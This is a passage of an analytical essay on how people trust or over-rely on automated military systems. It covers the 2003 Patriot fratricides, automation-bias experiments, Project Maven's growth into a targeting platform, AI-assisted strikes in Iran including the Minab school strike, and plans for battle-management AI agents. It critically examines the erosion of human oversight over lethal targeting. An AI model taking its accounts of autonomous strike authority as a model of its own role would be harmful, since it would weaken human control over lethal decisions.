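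If Nolla replaced the underlying model after patient 500, the clean record would apply only to the old one. AI companies face the same problem whenever they test a new model before release. An earlier Utah pilot, in which another company's AI renews nearly 200 common medicines, handled changed conditions sensibly. According to Politico, doctors were to review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, so that success with one class would not count as evidence for another. A clean record in one class would support "below 1.2%" only for that class.

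Utah's review of 500 prescriptions and Israel's reported check of several hundred names provided about the same amount of evidence. The Israeli check reportedly found that one name in ten was wrong, and the army approved broad use without intermediate steps, even though errors could kill whole families. Utah limited the harm an error could do, raised the system's authority in steps, and kept checking afterwards.

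The first patient gets a prescription on the first day, so an army could copy the stages in an emergency without delaying a tool's first use. A drone unit might approve each of the first 100 targets that its software picked. The software could then attack the next 400 without approval, and the unit would review the video afterward. This second stage would work only where the video survived. Jamming, the main reason for letting a drone attack without approval, often cuts the video.

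## Why operators rely on a machine too little or too much

Like Utah's doctors checking prescriptions, a drone crew that approves targets can stop a mistake only if it notices it. Disuse means ignoring a tool, or switching it off, when it would have helped, as American submariners may have done with the improved magnetic exploder. Over-reliance is the opposite error, accepting a machine's output when a reasonable check would have shown that it was wrong. Its causes include automation bias and lack of time.

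People can become worse at catching a machine's errors as the machine becomes more reliable. Suppose an officer reviews 1,000 targets picked by software, and 100 of them are wrong. Because errors are common, the officer checks carefully and catches 90, so 10 get through. Developers then improve the software until only one target in 1,000 is wrong. After weeks of seeing correct targets, the officer reads quickly and would catch only three errors in ten. On average, 0.7 errors per 1,000 targets now get through, which is still a large improvement. But a commander who assumes the officer still catches nine errors in ten will expect 0.1, underestimating the risk by a factor of seven.

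More errors get through if conditions change. If the enemy finds a disguise that raises the error rate to 5%, the software makes 50 errors and the inattentive officer misses 35 of them, which is more than got through with the bad software.

In a simple flight simulation by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), volunteers kept an aircraft on course and managed its fuel while a program monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. The volunteers caught about four-fifths of the missed faults when the program's reliability varied, but only about a third when it stayed constant. Volunteers who only had to watch the gauges did well in both conditions. Constant reliability seems to make people less watchful mainly when other work competes for their attention, as it does in most command posts.

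### The Patriot's automatic mode

The Patriot is the US Army's main weapon against aircraft and ballistic missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the Army came to rely on it too much. John Hawley, an Army psychologist, began working on the system in the late 1970s and led a study of its failures in 2003. He had warned the Army beforehand, so he has some interest in showing he was right, but official inquiries support much of his account.

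In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot battery fires only after a person approves the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it, and the crew has few other ways to influence it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, the short-lived American defence against nuclear missiles. In a nuclear attack, one warhead that gets through can destroy a city, so a mistaken shot matters little by comparison. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly. Hawley's early studies found its software too "brittle" for that job, meaning it handled ambiguous situations badly. When the Patriot entered service in January 1984, the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode.

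That changed in the Gulf War of 1991. People can't follow a ballistic missile engagement quickly enough to approve each step, so Patriot crews switched to automatic against Iraq's Scud missiles. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Patriots shot none down, and the Army came home proud of them. That pride may have been misplaced, because Theodore Postol, who later disputed Iron Dome's record, argued that the Patriot had missed most of the Scuds.

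In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on what automation research implied for air defence, and urged system and training developers to be cautious with the automatic mode. Despite his warning, the Army kept using that mode and also reduced the experience and training of its crews.

### The Tornado and the F-18

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the Patriot battery's software had classified the aircraft as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars.

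The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had failed without its crew knowing. Caplin (2004), the minister who reported the RAF inquiry to Parliament, also said that the software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad, and that the rules for firing in self-defence were too weak to protect a friendly aircraft. The RAF's investigators found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and that the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. If the Patriot crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

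The battery was also operating in "autonomous mode" because part of its communications equipment was still on its way to the Gulf, FlightGlobal reported. Here the term means that the battery was out of contact with other units, not that the software could do more without the crew. US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). On the evidence, that seems fair, since the crew did what the Army had taught them to do and had little besides the software's label to go on.

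Commanders responded by telling batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but no launcher would fire until someone made it ready, which was supposed to give people a chance to check the software's decision.

About ten days later, interference between radars produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who supervised several batteries from a battalion command post, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. The director meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile at the predicted location, and the interceptor's seeker locked onto a US Navy F-18 instead. The Register (2004) reported that the pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk and died instantly.

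An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because it found there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers that judgment hindsight and doubts that the crew knew they had engaged an aircraft. Under the new safeguard, one order meant both "get ready" and "fire", a flaw that would have been easy to miss under pressure. The director was in the loop but did not know, or did not remember, what the order would set off.

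### Why two errors in eleven shots

American Patriot batteries fired on nine Iraqi missiles and two allied aircraft during the invasion. In a third incident, a Patriot radar wrongly tracked an American fighter, and the pilot attacked the radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, still called the Patriot a substantial success. It blamed the shootdowns on poor identification of friendly aircraft, a failure to combine data from different sensors, and a way of operating that left too much to the software. Exercises had repeatedly shown the identification problem, and the task force could not explain why nobody had fixed it.

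The task force also pointed out that allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties within reach of some 60 batteries, so the batteries had millions of chances to mistake a friend for an enemy. Suppose there were a million such chances, and the software mislabelled an aircraft as a missile once in every 500,000. It would label two aircraft as missiles. If it also labelled nine real missiles correctly, the label "missile" would be wrong 2 times in 11, or 18% of the time. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, the same error rate would have made the label wrong 2 times in 902, or about 0.2% of the time.

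This is why crews could learn so little from a high success rate in tests. The automatic mode suited a heavy missile attack, in which nearly every alarm is real. Over Iraq there were many friendly aircraft and almost no enemy targets, so crews needed to treat each alarm with more suspicion.

### The Air Force takes over the decision

Army Patriot batteries operate under Air Force control in the field. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission from an Air Force controller. A ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a battery to ask. In Hawley's view, this restriction took the Patriot out of combat. No more Iraqi missiles came, so nobody learned how much harm it would have done.

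The batteries did not regain their old authority when the war ended. In January 2017, almost 14 years later, Hawley wrote that similar restrictions still applied and that the Air Force retained authority over any Patriot shot. The Patriot kept its automatic mode, but authority over when to use it moved from the batteries to other people. The force had gone from one error to the other within two weeks, from trusting the Patriot too much to being almost unable to use it.

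The Army also added another layer of oversight to firing decisions, taught crews to question the software's labels, and put incidents like those of 2003 into training. But it did not make training much longer, and it kept moving soldiers to other jobs before they became proficient. Hawley reports that crews testing later software upgrades still made similar mistakes, particularly when something unexpected happened.

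A specialist on the Army's inquiry told Hawley that his 1992 paper "predicted everything that happened". Hawley himself claims only that researchers can predict what kinds of errors automation will cause, but not when or how often they will happen.

### What soldiers and officers say

Most research on military trust asks people for their opinions. Macdonald and Schneider surveyed and interviewed the troops who call in air strikes, and reported the results in *Why Troops Don't Trust Drones* (2017) and a fuller 2019 paper. The surveyed troops, like the Marines in the interviews, preferred crewed aircraft when soldiers on the ground were under fire. Drone operators disputed the findings. The study measured trust in the drones' remote pilots more than trust in machines.

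Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, reports an experiment from October 2023 with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train many future generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI system that the Army used in a large war. Lushenko randomly varied nine features, including its accuracy and the number of civilians killed, and the officers rated their trust from 1 to 5. Nearly 100 of them gave usable answers, according to Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*. The main effects, converted here to points on that scale, were:

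| Change in the description | Change in stated trust |
|---|---|
| Most civilian deaths instead of fewest | −1.2 |
| Highest precision instead of moderate | +0.4 |
| International oversight instead of none | +0.4 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with people | −0.4 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.2 |

The officers' ratings were less sceptical than Lushenko's description of them. Fully autonomous systems averaged about 3.4 out of 5, slightly on the trusting side of neutral, and systems that shared control with people averaged about 3.7. Some of the officers' comments were sceptical, however. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Whether China or Russia also had the technology made no clear difference.

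The largest effect is also the hardest to apply, because the officers knew how many civilians had died before they rated the system, whereas a crew has to decide before anyone knows. A repeat of the experiment in November 2023 found that nearly 500 officer cadets were more trusting than the senior officers and more willing to accept inaccurate systems that contributed a great deal to the mission. The cadets are younger and more like the people who will operate the tools.

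### What people do with a machine's advice

None of these studies measured reliance. Lushenko suggests his results count against the idea that soldiers uncritically defer to machines, but an officer can rate a system 3 out of 5 on a questionnaire and still approve everything it recommends.

Horowitz and Kahn came closer to measuring reliance in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, showed some of them advice from an AI or a human analyst, and let them change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little experience deferred to it too readily, and the tendency levelled off among the most experienced. The participants were civilians with nothing at stake. The study also compared people who already differed in their experience of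 AI, so other differences between them could explain the results.

Holbrook and colleagues (2024) gave civilian volunteers a simulated task of telling enemies from civilians and deciding whether to kill. A robot then disagreed with some of their answers at random. The volunteers reversed their decision in most of those cases, and they did substantially worse as a result. Salatino and colleagues (2025) had cadets play drone operators deciding whether to attack when civilians might be hurt. An aggressive AI adviser and a cautious one both influenced the cadets' decisions, and the cadets felt less responsible when an AI was involved.

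The surveys find that people are wary of machines, while the experiments on behaviour mostly find that people defer to them. These results are compatible, because people may dislike the idea of a machine deciding and still give way when it contradicts them about a blurry picture they saw briefly.

### Under fire

Lushenko notes that his survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lost sleep of a crisis. The available evidence on how people in real danger treat machines is mixed. The ground controllers in Macdonald and Schneider's survey were less inclined to use drones as the danger grew, whereas the Patriot crew, believing that a missile was coming at them, accepted the software's output.

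The difference may be that a controller who distrusts drones can ask for a crewed aircraft, while the Patriot crew had one minute, one radar picture and a drill that taught them to fire. Peacetime attitudes probably help predict which tools soldiers request and which they leave unused, but they are a poor guide to what the same soldiers will do when they have only a minute to decide. Training matters more then, as the theory of threat rigidity would predict.

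War can also overcome reluctance to use machines. Seck (2026) reports in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads the Air Force's special operations command, said "necessity had been the mother of invention" in getting his service to apply existing machine-learning tools in combat. A commander's praise during a campaign is good evidence that people are using a tool, but weak evidence of how well it works.

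### Training, confidence scores and manual practice

Hawley's first remedy is to show crews when the system fails. He wants them to train on "tough cases" instead of rote drills, and to build trust gradually, separately for each kind of situation. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested a version of this with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial plant with an automated adviser. Those who had seen the adviser fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, although the training didn't remove the risk that people would follow bad advice.

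Another remedy is to show operators the machine's confidence in each case. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) put 30 flying instructors in a simulator with a program that advised them on ice building up on the aircraft. All of them knew how reliable the program was overall, and half also saw its confidence from moment to moment. That half stalled less often and was quicker to abandon a response that wasn't working. This helps only if the machine's confidence is accurate. A display that showed high confidence in the false missile track of 2003 would have made matters worse.

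Operators can also take the task back for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) returned to the simulated engine gauges and had some volunteers do the monitoring by hand for ten minutes midway through the experiment. Those volunteers later caught more of the program's failures than people who had left it running throughout. This would be easy to copy where a person can still do the job. No crew can intercept a ballistic missile by hand, though, and Hawley warns that simulators are worst at reproducing the extreme situations in which human skill matters most.

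All three experiments were small or short, and none involved combat. Training on failures has the strongest case, because it matches what went wrong with the Patriot. But none of these remedies gives an operator more time. In a mass missile attack, a crew that checks every shot will let missiles through, and Hawley counts that as an error too.

### The Air Force's argument over AI agents

The US Air Force spent much of 2026 arguing about how far its people should trust AI. In May, Vice President JD Vance told graduating cadets not to "submit" to it (Stassis, 2026, *Vance advises Air Force Academy graduates to not concede decision making*). Two months later, former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall compared human operators with machines and said "Let the AI do it" (Stassis, 2026, *‘Let the AI do it’*).

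The Air Force wants to fly semi-autonomous aircraft alongside its fighters. Kendall said that operators "have to accumulate a basis for trust over time" through simulations and exercises (Stassis (2026), in *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). Hawley would probably agree, provided the exercises include the machine's failures.

Companies that sell these tools tend to treat distrust as the problem. At an Air Force conference in September, Michael Hiatt of Epirus, which makes directed-energy weapons for stopping drones, said that airmen need to trust their systems when they have only seconds to act. He described a progression in which people begin inside the decision loop and eventually only start the loop and stay outside it (Barrett, 2026, *‘It’s not science fiction’*). He may be right about drone swarms, since each shot is cheap and the weapon does little damage to anything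 else, but Patriot crews had trusted their system in the way he recommends.

It is harder to judge how much to rely on AI agents because they do so many different things. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) argues that commanders should treat agents as subordinates, qualify them task by task, and take responsibility for what they do. He cites test results in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice at a ten-second task that a much older model could do. An operator who had watched the long task would have no reason to check the short one. Nichols's own experience comes from a hobby, running agents in his basement that search for cheap computer hardware, where a mistake does little harm. Still, certifying each task separately follows Hawley's advice that trust should depend on the situation.

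Major General Luke Cropsey, who oversaw the Air Force's battle-management programmes, preferred to keep AI's tasks narrow, at least at first. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, he reasoned that people would then know roughly what the answer should look like and could spot a bad one. This approach would have helped the Patriot's crews, but it also gives up much of the appeal of agents, which is their ability to handle long and varied work.

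In *Will airmen trust AI?*, Tucker (2026) expects that leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with agents. In May the Air Force's top enlisted leader, David Wolfe, announced a plan to give every airman a baseline of AI literacy, according to Aviation A2Z's *US Air Force launches AI training program for all airmen* (2026). If Horowitz and Kahn's pattern holds for airmen, a short introduction could take them from mild suspicion to the level of knowledge at which people defer too much. A course that required airmen to catch an agent's mistakes would probably work better than one that only taught them to use it.

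## Project Maven, from a rejected prototype to a wartime targeting system

The Air Force's argument is mostly about tools that few of its people have used in combat, whereas Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, has been in the field since 2017. It began as software that marked objects in drone video, and the first operators to receive it disconnected it. Less than nine years later, the targeting platform that grew out of it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours.

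Most of what outsiders know about the years between comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist whose book *Project Maven* (2026) draws on hundreds of interviews. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project until late 2021, spoke to her every Friday for a year. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, praises the book's neutrality but wonders whether insiders sometimes gave Manson a curated view. That risk is greatest where Cukor is the main source on his own motives, and smaller for accounts of the project's failures, which insiders had little reason to invent.

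### A white dot on a screen

When American forces seized the airport at Kandahar, a few months after 11 September 2001, Cukor was an intelligence officer with a computer that took up a seat on the helicopter. He kept the names of al-Qaeda targets in Excel and the links between them in PowerPoint. The fighting had blown in the windows of his room, and the computer was mainly useful as a heater, Manson says in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*.

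In 2011 Cukor helped bring software from Palantir, a data-analysis company, to American forces in Afghanistan. The software had 250 users within eight weeks. It combined records that different units had kept separately, which showed that American troops had raided one location at least 20 times. Cukor came to think that the United States had plenty of firepower but poor records for deciding where to use it.

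Some years later, at the Pentagon, Cukor proposed using AI to search drone video. In one case, five people had watched a screen all day and still missed a lot. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, liked the idea and asked for a demonstration. One of Cukor's colleagues paid a San Francisco startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage, and the model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. The demonstration convinced Work, who formally approved Project Maven in April 2017.

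Work told Manson that he had always wanted AI for autonomy, both in software that matches targets with weapons and in robots that cross the front line ahead of soldiers. The pressure in 2017 came from a possible war with China rather than a current fight for survival. A draft study that Cukor commissioned warned of catastrophe for any country that neglected existential war because it was rare. In *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson suggests that Americans invented the fear of Chinese military AI "a little bit" to justify their own programme, since American documents raised the subject before Chinese ones did. But China's forces were growing, so the worry had some basis.

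Cukor and his backers wanted to use Maven for targeting from the outset, according to *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from Manson's book. Officials said publicly that it had nothing to do with targeting, so there was little public argument about how much authority the software should eventually have.

### Somalia

Robert Work wanted AI in the field by the end of 2017. The armed services resisted, so the team turned to a commander in Somalia whom one of its members already knew. The team also liked Somalia because a failure there would upset fewer people. It took shortcuts to get the software onto old military computers quickly. Drew Cukor would not break the law, but he was more willing to break policy.

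The software processed each frame of video separately, so its markings flickered. If a video has 30 frames a second and the model detects a truck in 80% of them, the box around the truck vanishes about six times a second. The software also marked far too many things. The special operators found the markings distracting and disconnected the software.

The project then sent someone who understood drone surveillance to work alongside the analysts, in effect as free labour. This person persuaded them to try the software again and adjusted it with them. They considered, for example, whether to mark a person with an outline or with a solid blob, which might hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. Then, during a live raid, an algorithm marked someone hiding in the bushes whom no human screener had noticed. That began to win over even some of the project's own doubters.

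Maven's detections were still wrong more than half the time, but a tool that only advises can be useful at that rate. If the software draws 100 boxes in an hour and 60 are wrong, an analyst who spends three seconds dismissing each wrong one loses three minutes. Most soldiers would accept that delay to find one hidden gunman. One success during a raid is weak evidence of how often the software would help, but it was a good reason to keep trying it. The helper mattered as much as the raid, because he or she could see what annoyed the operators and get it changed. American submariners in 1942 could not get their torpedoes changed this way.

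The same ability had a very different result in October 2019, when American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, Syria. As in the earlier raid, Maven detected something people had missed, this time a nearby vehicle, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. But detecting a vehicle doesn't show who is in it, and the men inside were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press, according to Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Two of them died and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

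Shabibi sees no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes the figures he uses, which come from the monitoring group Airwars. Airwars recorded 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven reached Somalia, and 153 alleged strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52, but most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes.

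Maven could have contributed by making targets easier to find. But shortly before it arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, where strikes no longer had to meet a standard of near certainty. Operators also had the software disconnected for some of that time. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so the figures can't show whether Maven made those strikes more or less dangerous to civilians.

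### Google leaves and Palantir arrives

Cukor had wanted Google, which he considered the best AI company in the world. Its research groups, DeepMind and Google Brain, showed no interest, but its cloud business was looking for customers and supplied algorithms. The cloud business also began work on what Cukor imagined as a Google Earth for war, a map on which an operator could click a dot and get its coordinates.

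Many Google employees learned of the contract in 2018 and protested. Google decided not to renew it and promised not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, a promise it dropped less than seven years later. Google's algorithms stayed in use after the contract ended in 2019 because another company maintained them. Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work.

One member of the Maven team later blamed Google's resistance for the drone strike that killed ten Afghan civilians during the American withdrawal from Kabul in 2021. He argued that AI on the drone's video feed would have saved them. This is hard to accept because the crew could see the car they hit but were wrong about who was driving it and why.

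After Google's decision, Cukor flew to see Palantir and asked it to build the map. The company wanted to analyse data rather than make a user interface, so Cukor had to persuade it. Over about six months, it developed a pilot in competition with others, including Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory. Palantir largely won, and its prototype became the Maven Smart System. Palantir's business with the Pentagon had been shrinking, and one member of the project said Maven "brought Palantir back to life".

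Colleagues accused Cukor of favouring Palantir, which he firmly denies, but there is good evidence that he was close to the company. He had known Palantir since 2009, spent hours at its offices on Friday nights, and advised it on how to improve its standing at the Pentagon, where people found it arrogant. Manson concludes that he always expected Palantir to win.

Improper favour is a more serious charge, but the evidence for it is much thinner. Manson understands that no complaint against Cukor was upheld. Some rivals dropped out on their own, and after leaving the Marines Cukor went to work for J.P. Morgan, not Palantir. He also had a respectable reason to prefer Palantir, having seen its software work in Afghanistan. Even so, a competition whose organizer expects a particular winner is a poor way to find out whether another company could have done better. Iron Dome's champion had a similar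 attachment to Rafael. The Pentagon now depends so heavily on Palantir that Bateman, a former Pentagon adviser, worries the company could raise prices or stop improving the product.

### Seventy targets a day

In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, based at Fort Bragg in North Carolina, began testing whether the Maven Smart System could help directly with targeting. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the corps sent people to Europe to help set up a targeting cell. The algorithms performed badly at first because nobody had trained them on snow or Russian tanks. The team collected more satellite images, including some of the long column of vehicles heading for Kyiv, and had its contractors retrain the models overnight.

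By May the corps was regularly sending the Ukrainians "points of interest", a phrase American officials chose to avoid seeming to pick targets in someone else's war. Each gave a place, an elevation and a time. The corps sent 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest, or about one every five minutes. Sometimes only seconds passed between an American finding something and the Ukrainians acting on it.

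Some of the locations were off by as much as 50 metres, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, a discussion of Manson's book. A satellite-guided rocket flies to the coordinates it receives, so an error of that size can make it miss entirely or hit a neighbouring house.

Cukor's most disputed decision had been to push barely tested software into real wars. He argued that it would never become reliable anywhere else. The war in Ukraine partly supports his argument. Laboratory testers would not have thought to prepare the software for that particular convoy in the snow, and a country fighting for its survival had good reason to accept imperfect help. The argument is weaker for Somalia and Syria, where the people exposed to the software's mistakes had not asked for its help.

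### What persuaded Admiral Whitworth

In 2022 the Pentagon split Maven up and gave much of it to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery. The agency's new head, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, was a career intelligence officer with long experience of targeting. Kraus writes that he had been a pointed sceptic of Maven but was fully convinced of its value within a few years.

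Months after the NGA took over Maven, Whitworth said that the technology had improved a great deal and that commanders were using it routinely, according to Defense Daily's *Maven AI/ML Platform Contributing Big Time To Operations, NGA Chief Says*. He also hired O'Callaghan, the 18th Airborne Corps' former chief of fires, who had been instrumental in Maven's use there, AFCEA reported. Having used the system himself, O'Callaghan could tell Whitworth things about it that a contractor could not.

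Whitworth was still careful in August 2024, when he told reporters that distinguishing combatants from civilians was among the hardest things he had done in more than 35 years (Defense Writers Group, 2024). He announced a trial scheme to accredit AI models by reviewing how their developers had built and tested them. He warned that clever enemies would try to confuse the models, but said he trusted analysts with decades of experience to notice.

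By May 2025 he was describing an "unchained phase". Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) reports the evidence he gave:

- In a recent exercise, one targeting cell cut the time from detecting a target to engaging it from hours to minutes.
- A team of 20 at Fort Bragg had matched or beaten the performance of the 2,000-person cell that handled urgent targets in the Iraq war of 2003.
- Maven had 20,000 active users, more than twice as many as in January.

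All of this concerns speed, staffing and popularity, but in 2024 he had worried about identifying people correctly. He may have seen good accuracy figures that he couldn't publish, as he declined even to reveal how many detections the models made each day. He also had a stake in the answer, because his agency ran the programme and wanted more computers and staff for it.

Whitworth said the Army hoped that units would eventually make 1,000 good decisions about targets in an hour. If all 20 people at Fort Bragg did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

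### Approval after approval

Maven's four dates are these:

| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| First demonstrated | By April 2017, with the $120,000 model |
| First used in earnest | December 2017, in Somalia |
| Used routinely | From about May 2022 in support of Ukraine, and more widely by 2024 |
| Allowed to act without approval of each action | No known date |

The date for wider use is based partly on a May 2024 contract that was to extend the system to thousands of users at five military commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A commander still approves each strike, so the fourth date remains blank, although Maven's share of the work has grown.

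When Manson watched the system's developers in 2023 and 2024, they counted six points at which people took part in the cycle that leads to a strike. Computers were replacing people at three of them, and at one a person was becoming a supervisor. Removing people can let more mistakes through even if the commander who gives final approval is as careful as before. Suppose 100 mistaken targets enter the process, and the person at each point has a 30% chance of noticing a mistake. About 12 mistakes get through with people at all six points, and about 34 with people at only three. The real difference could be smaller, because software catches some errors that people miss, and six people looking at the same misleading picture will tend to make the same mistake.

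One officer told Manson about rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." That might be sensible if the software is marking tanks in an empty field, but it might also be automation bias, and a log of the approvals would look the same either way. If the officer has stopped checking the algorithm's suggestions, the software has gained authority without anyone deciding to give it more.

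General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps during its early support for Ukraine, agreed wholeheartedly that Maven was a weapons system and expected all of it to be automated eventually. American leaders often promise always to keep a human in the loop. But as Manson points out, Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", which could mean supervision.

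### Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, has said that various AI tools cut some of its work from days or hours to seconds. It hasn't named the tools, but Manson reports that they include the Maven Smart System and Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. Claude speeds up the steps between a detection and a decision, but does not find targets in images.

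An NGA official told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that language models had raised it to 5,000. Strikes in the Iran war didn't come close to 5,000 a day. Manson and *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) report that American forces hit about 1,000 targets on the first day, about 6,000 in the first ten days, and 13,000 in the first month. The average therefore fell to about 560 a day over the nine days after the first, and to about 350 a day for the rest of the month. The supply of missiles, aircraft and worthwhile targets probably limited the campaign more than the software did. Manson also cautions that AI may not explain the first day's total, since planners can spend months preparing an opening attack.

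The number of strikes did not settle the war either. Almost nine months later, Iran was still attacking American forces, and few tankers risked the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Former officials said the AI systems had mostly worked as designed, but Cukor had wanted more than that. He told Manson that the aim should be to defeat an enemy rather than destroy it.

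### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing at least 123 children. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths in total and found grounds to believe that the strike was an American war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

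The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so the findings are known mainly through officials who spoke to Bloomberg. *Probe Reveals Reason for US Bombing of Iranian Girls School* (E. Pluribus Unum, 2026) reposts a summary of Bloomberg's June report written by RT, a Russian state outlet. It is a poor source, but its central point, that the intelligence was out of date, fits the other accounts. The official target database listed the site as a naval facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. In 2019 an American analyst noticed that it was a school and recorded this in a digital tool, but the correction never reached the commanders because the tool was not connected to the database. At least two such tools were not connected to it.

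The analyst's note had no effect for more than six years. This failure of field feedback resembles the handling of the 1941 Newport tests, whose results nobody passed on to the submarine commands.

In September, Bloomberg reported a longer list of causes from officials involved in the review, including old satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays this list, but its headline goes further than the evidence because AI was one of several contributors. Bloomberg has also reported that Maven recommended the site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that, in his opinion, a person had made the final decision.

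The meaning of "recommended" here is still unclear. Maven may simply have displayed a wrong entry from the database, in which case a planner with a paper list could have made the same mistake. Or it may have moved the site up the list, or made it look like such a certain target that nobody checked further. It is also not publicly known whether anyone checked a recent image, how long that person had, or whether Claude handled any of the information.

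Speed is a weak excuse in this case. A crew facing an incoming missile has seconds to act, but planners could have checked a building before the war. At ten minutes each, comparing 1,000 sites with recent images would take 167 hours, or a little over eight hours for a team of 20. Ten minutes might not always be enough to recognize a school, and some targets would have moved, but the effort would have been small compared with the harm it could prevent. Checking also becomes more valuable as the number of targets grows. If one entry in every 1,000 were wrong, a force that struck 13,000 targets would hit 13 wrong ones.

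### After Minab

Within about two weeks of the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire. No comparable restriction on Maven is publicly known. By early April, Deputy Defense Secretary Stephen Feinberg had issued a directive on Maven that treated AI-enabled decision-making as "the cornerstone" of the Pentagon's plan to connect its forces, according to the title of an article that Ethics Unwrapped cites. The department's latest budget request includes $58.5 billion for AI-enabled command and control.

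The difference may be who had the power to object. The Patriot had killed American and British aircrew, and the Air Force controlled its use. The dead at Minab were Iranian, and the military command that carried out the strike also ordered the inquiry. Bloomberg reported that officials finished the inquiry in April, but lawmakers were still demanding its findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The same month, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cited a CNN report that the military had postponed a related review of the intelligence. NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025, but even allied forces that use the system can't learn much from the case until the findings are published.

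### Agents, and the dispute with Anthropic

In December 2025 the Pentagon also opened GenAI.mil, a website that offers general-purpose commercial AI models to about three million military and civilian personnel. More than a million people had used it within about two months. It spread much faster than Maven, but that count may include people who tried it only once, so it doesn't measure how many rely on it.

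Agent Network, a project in the department's AI strategy of January 2026, is closer to the battlefield. It is meant to develop AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. If an agent offered a commander new target options within seconds, it would formally only be advising, but the commander wouldn't see the options it had discarded and might have no time to ask why. If the agent drew on the database that listed the Minab school as a naval site, it could also repeat that error faster.

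Other projects give machines more freedom. Manson describes two weapons under development, an aerial drone called Goalkeeper and an armed jet ski called Whiplash, that could find and attack targets at sea by themselves. In one test, an autonomous boat accidentally switched modes and capsized the boat towing it, leaving the captain in the water. The Pentagon is also running a $100 million contest for drone swarms that obey spoken commands.

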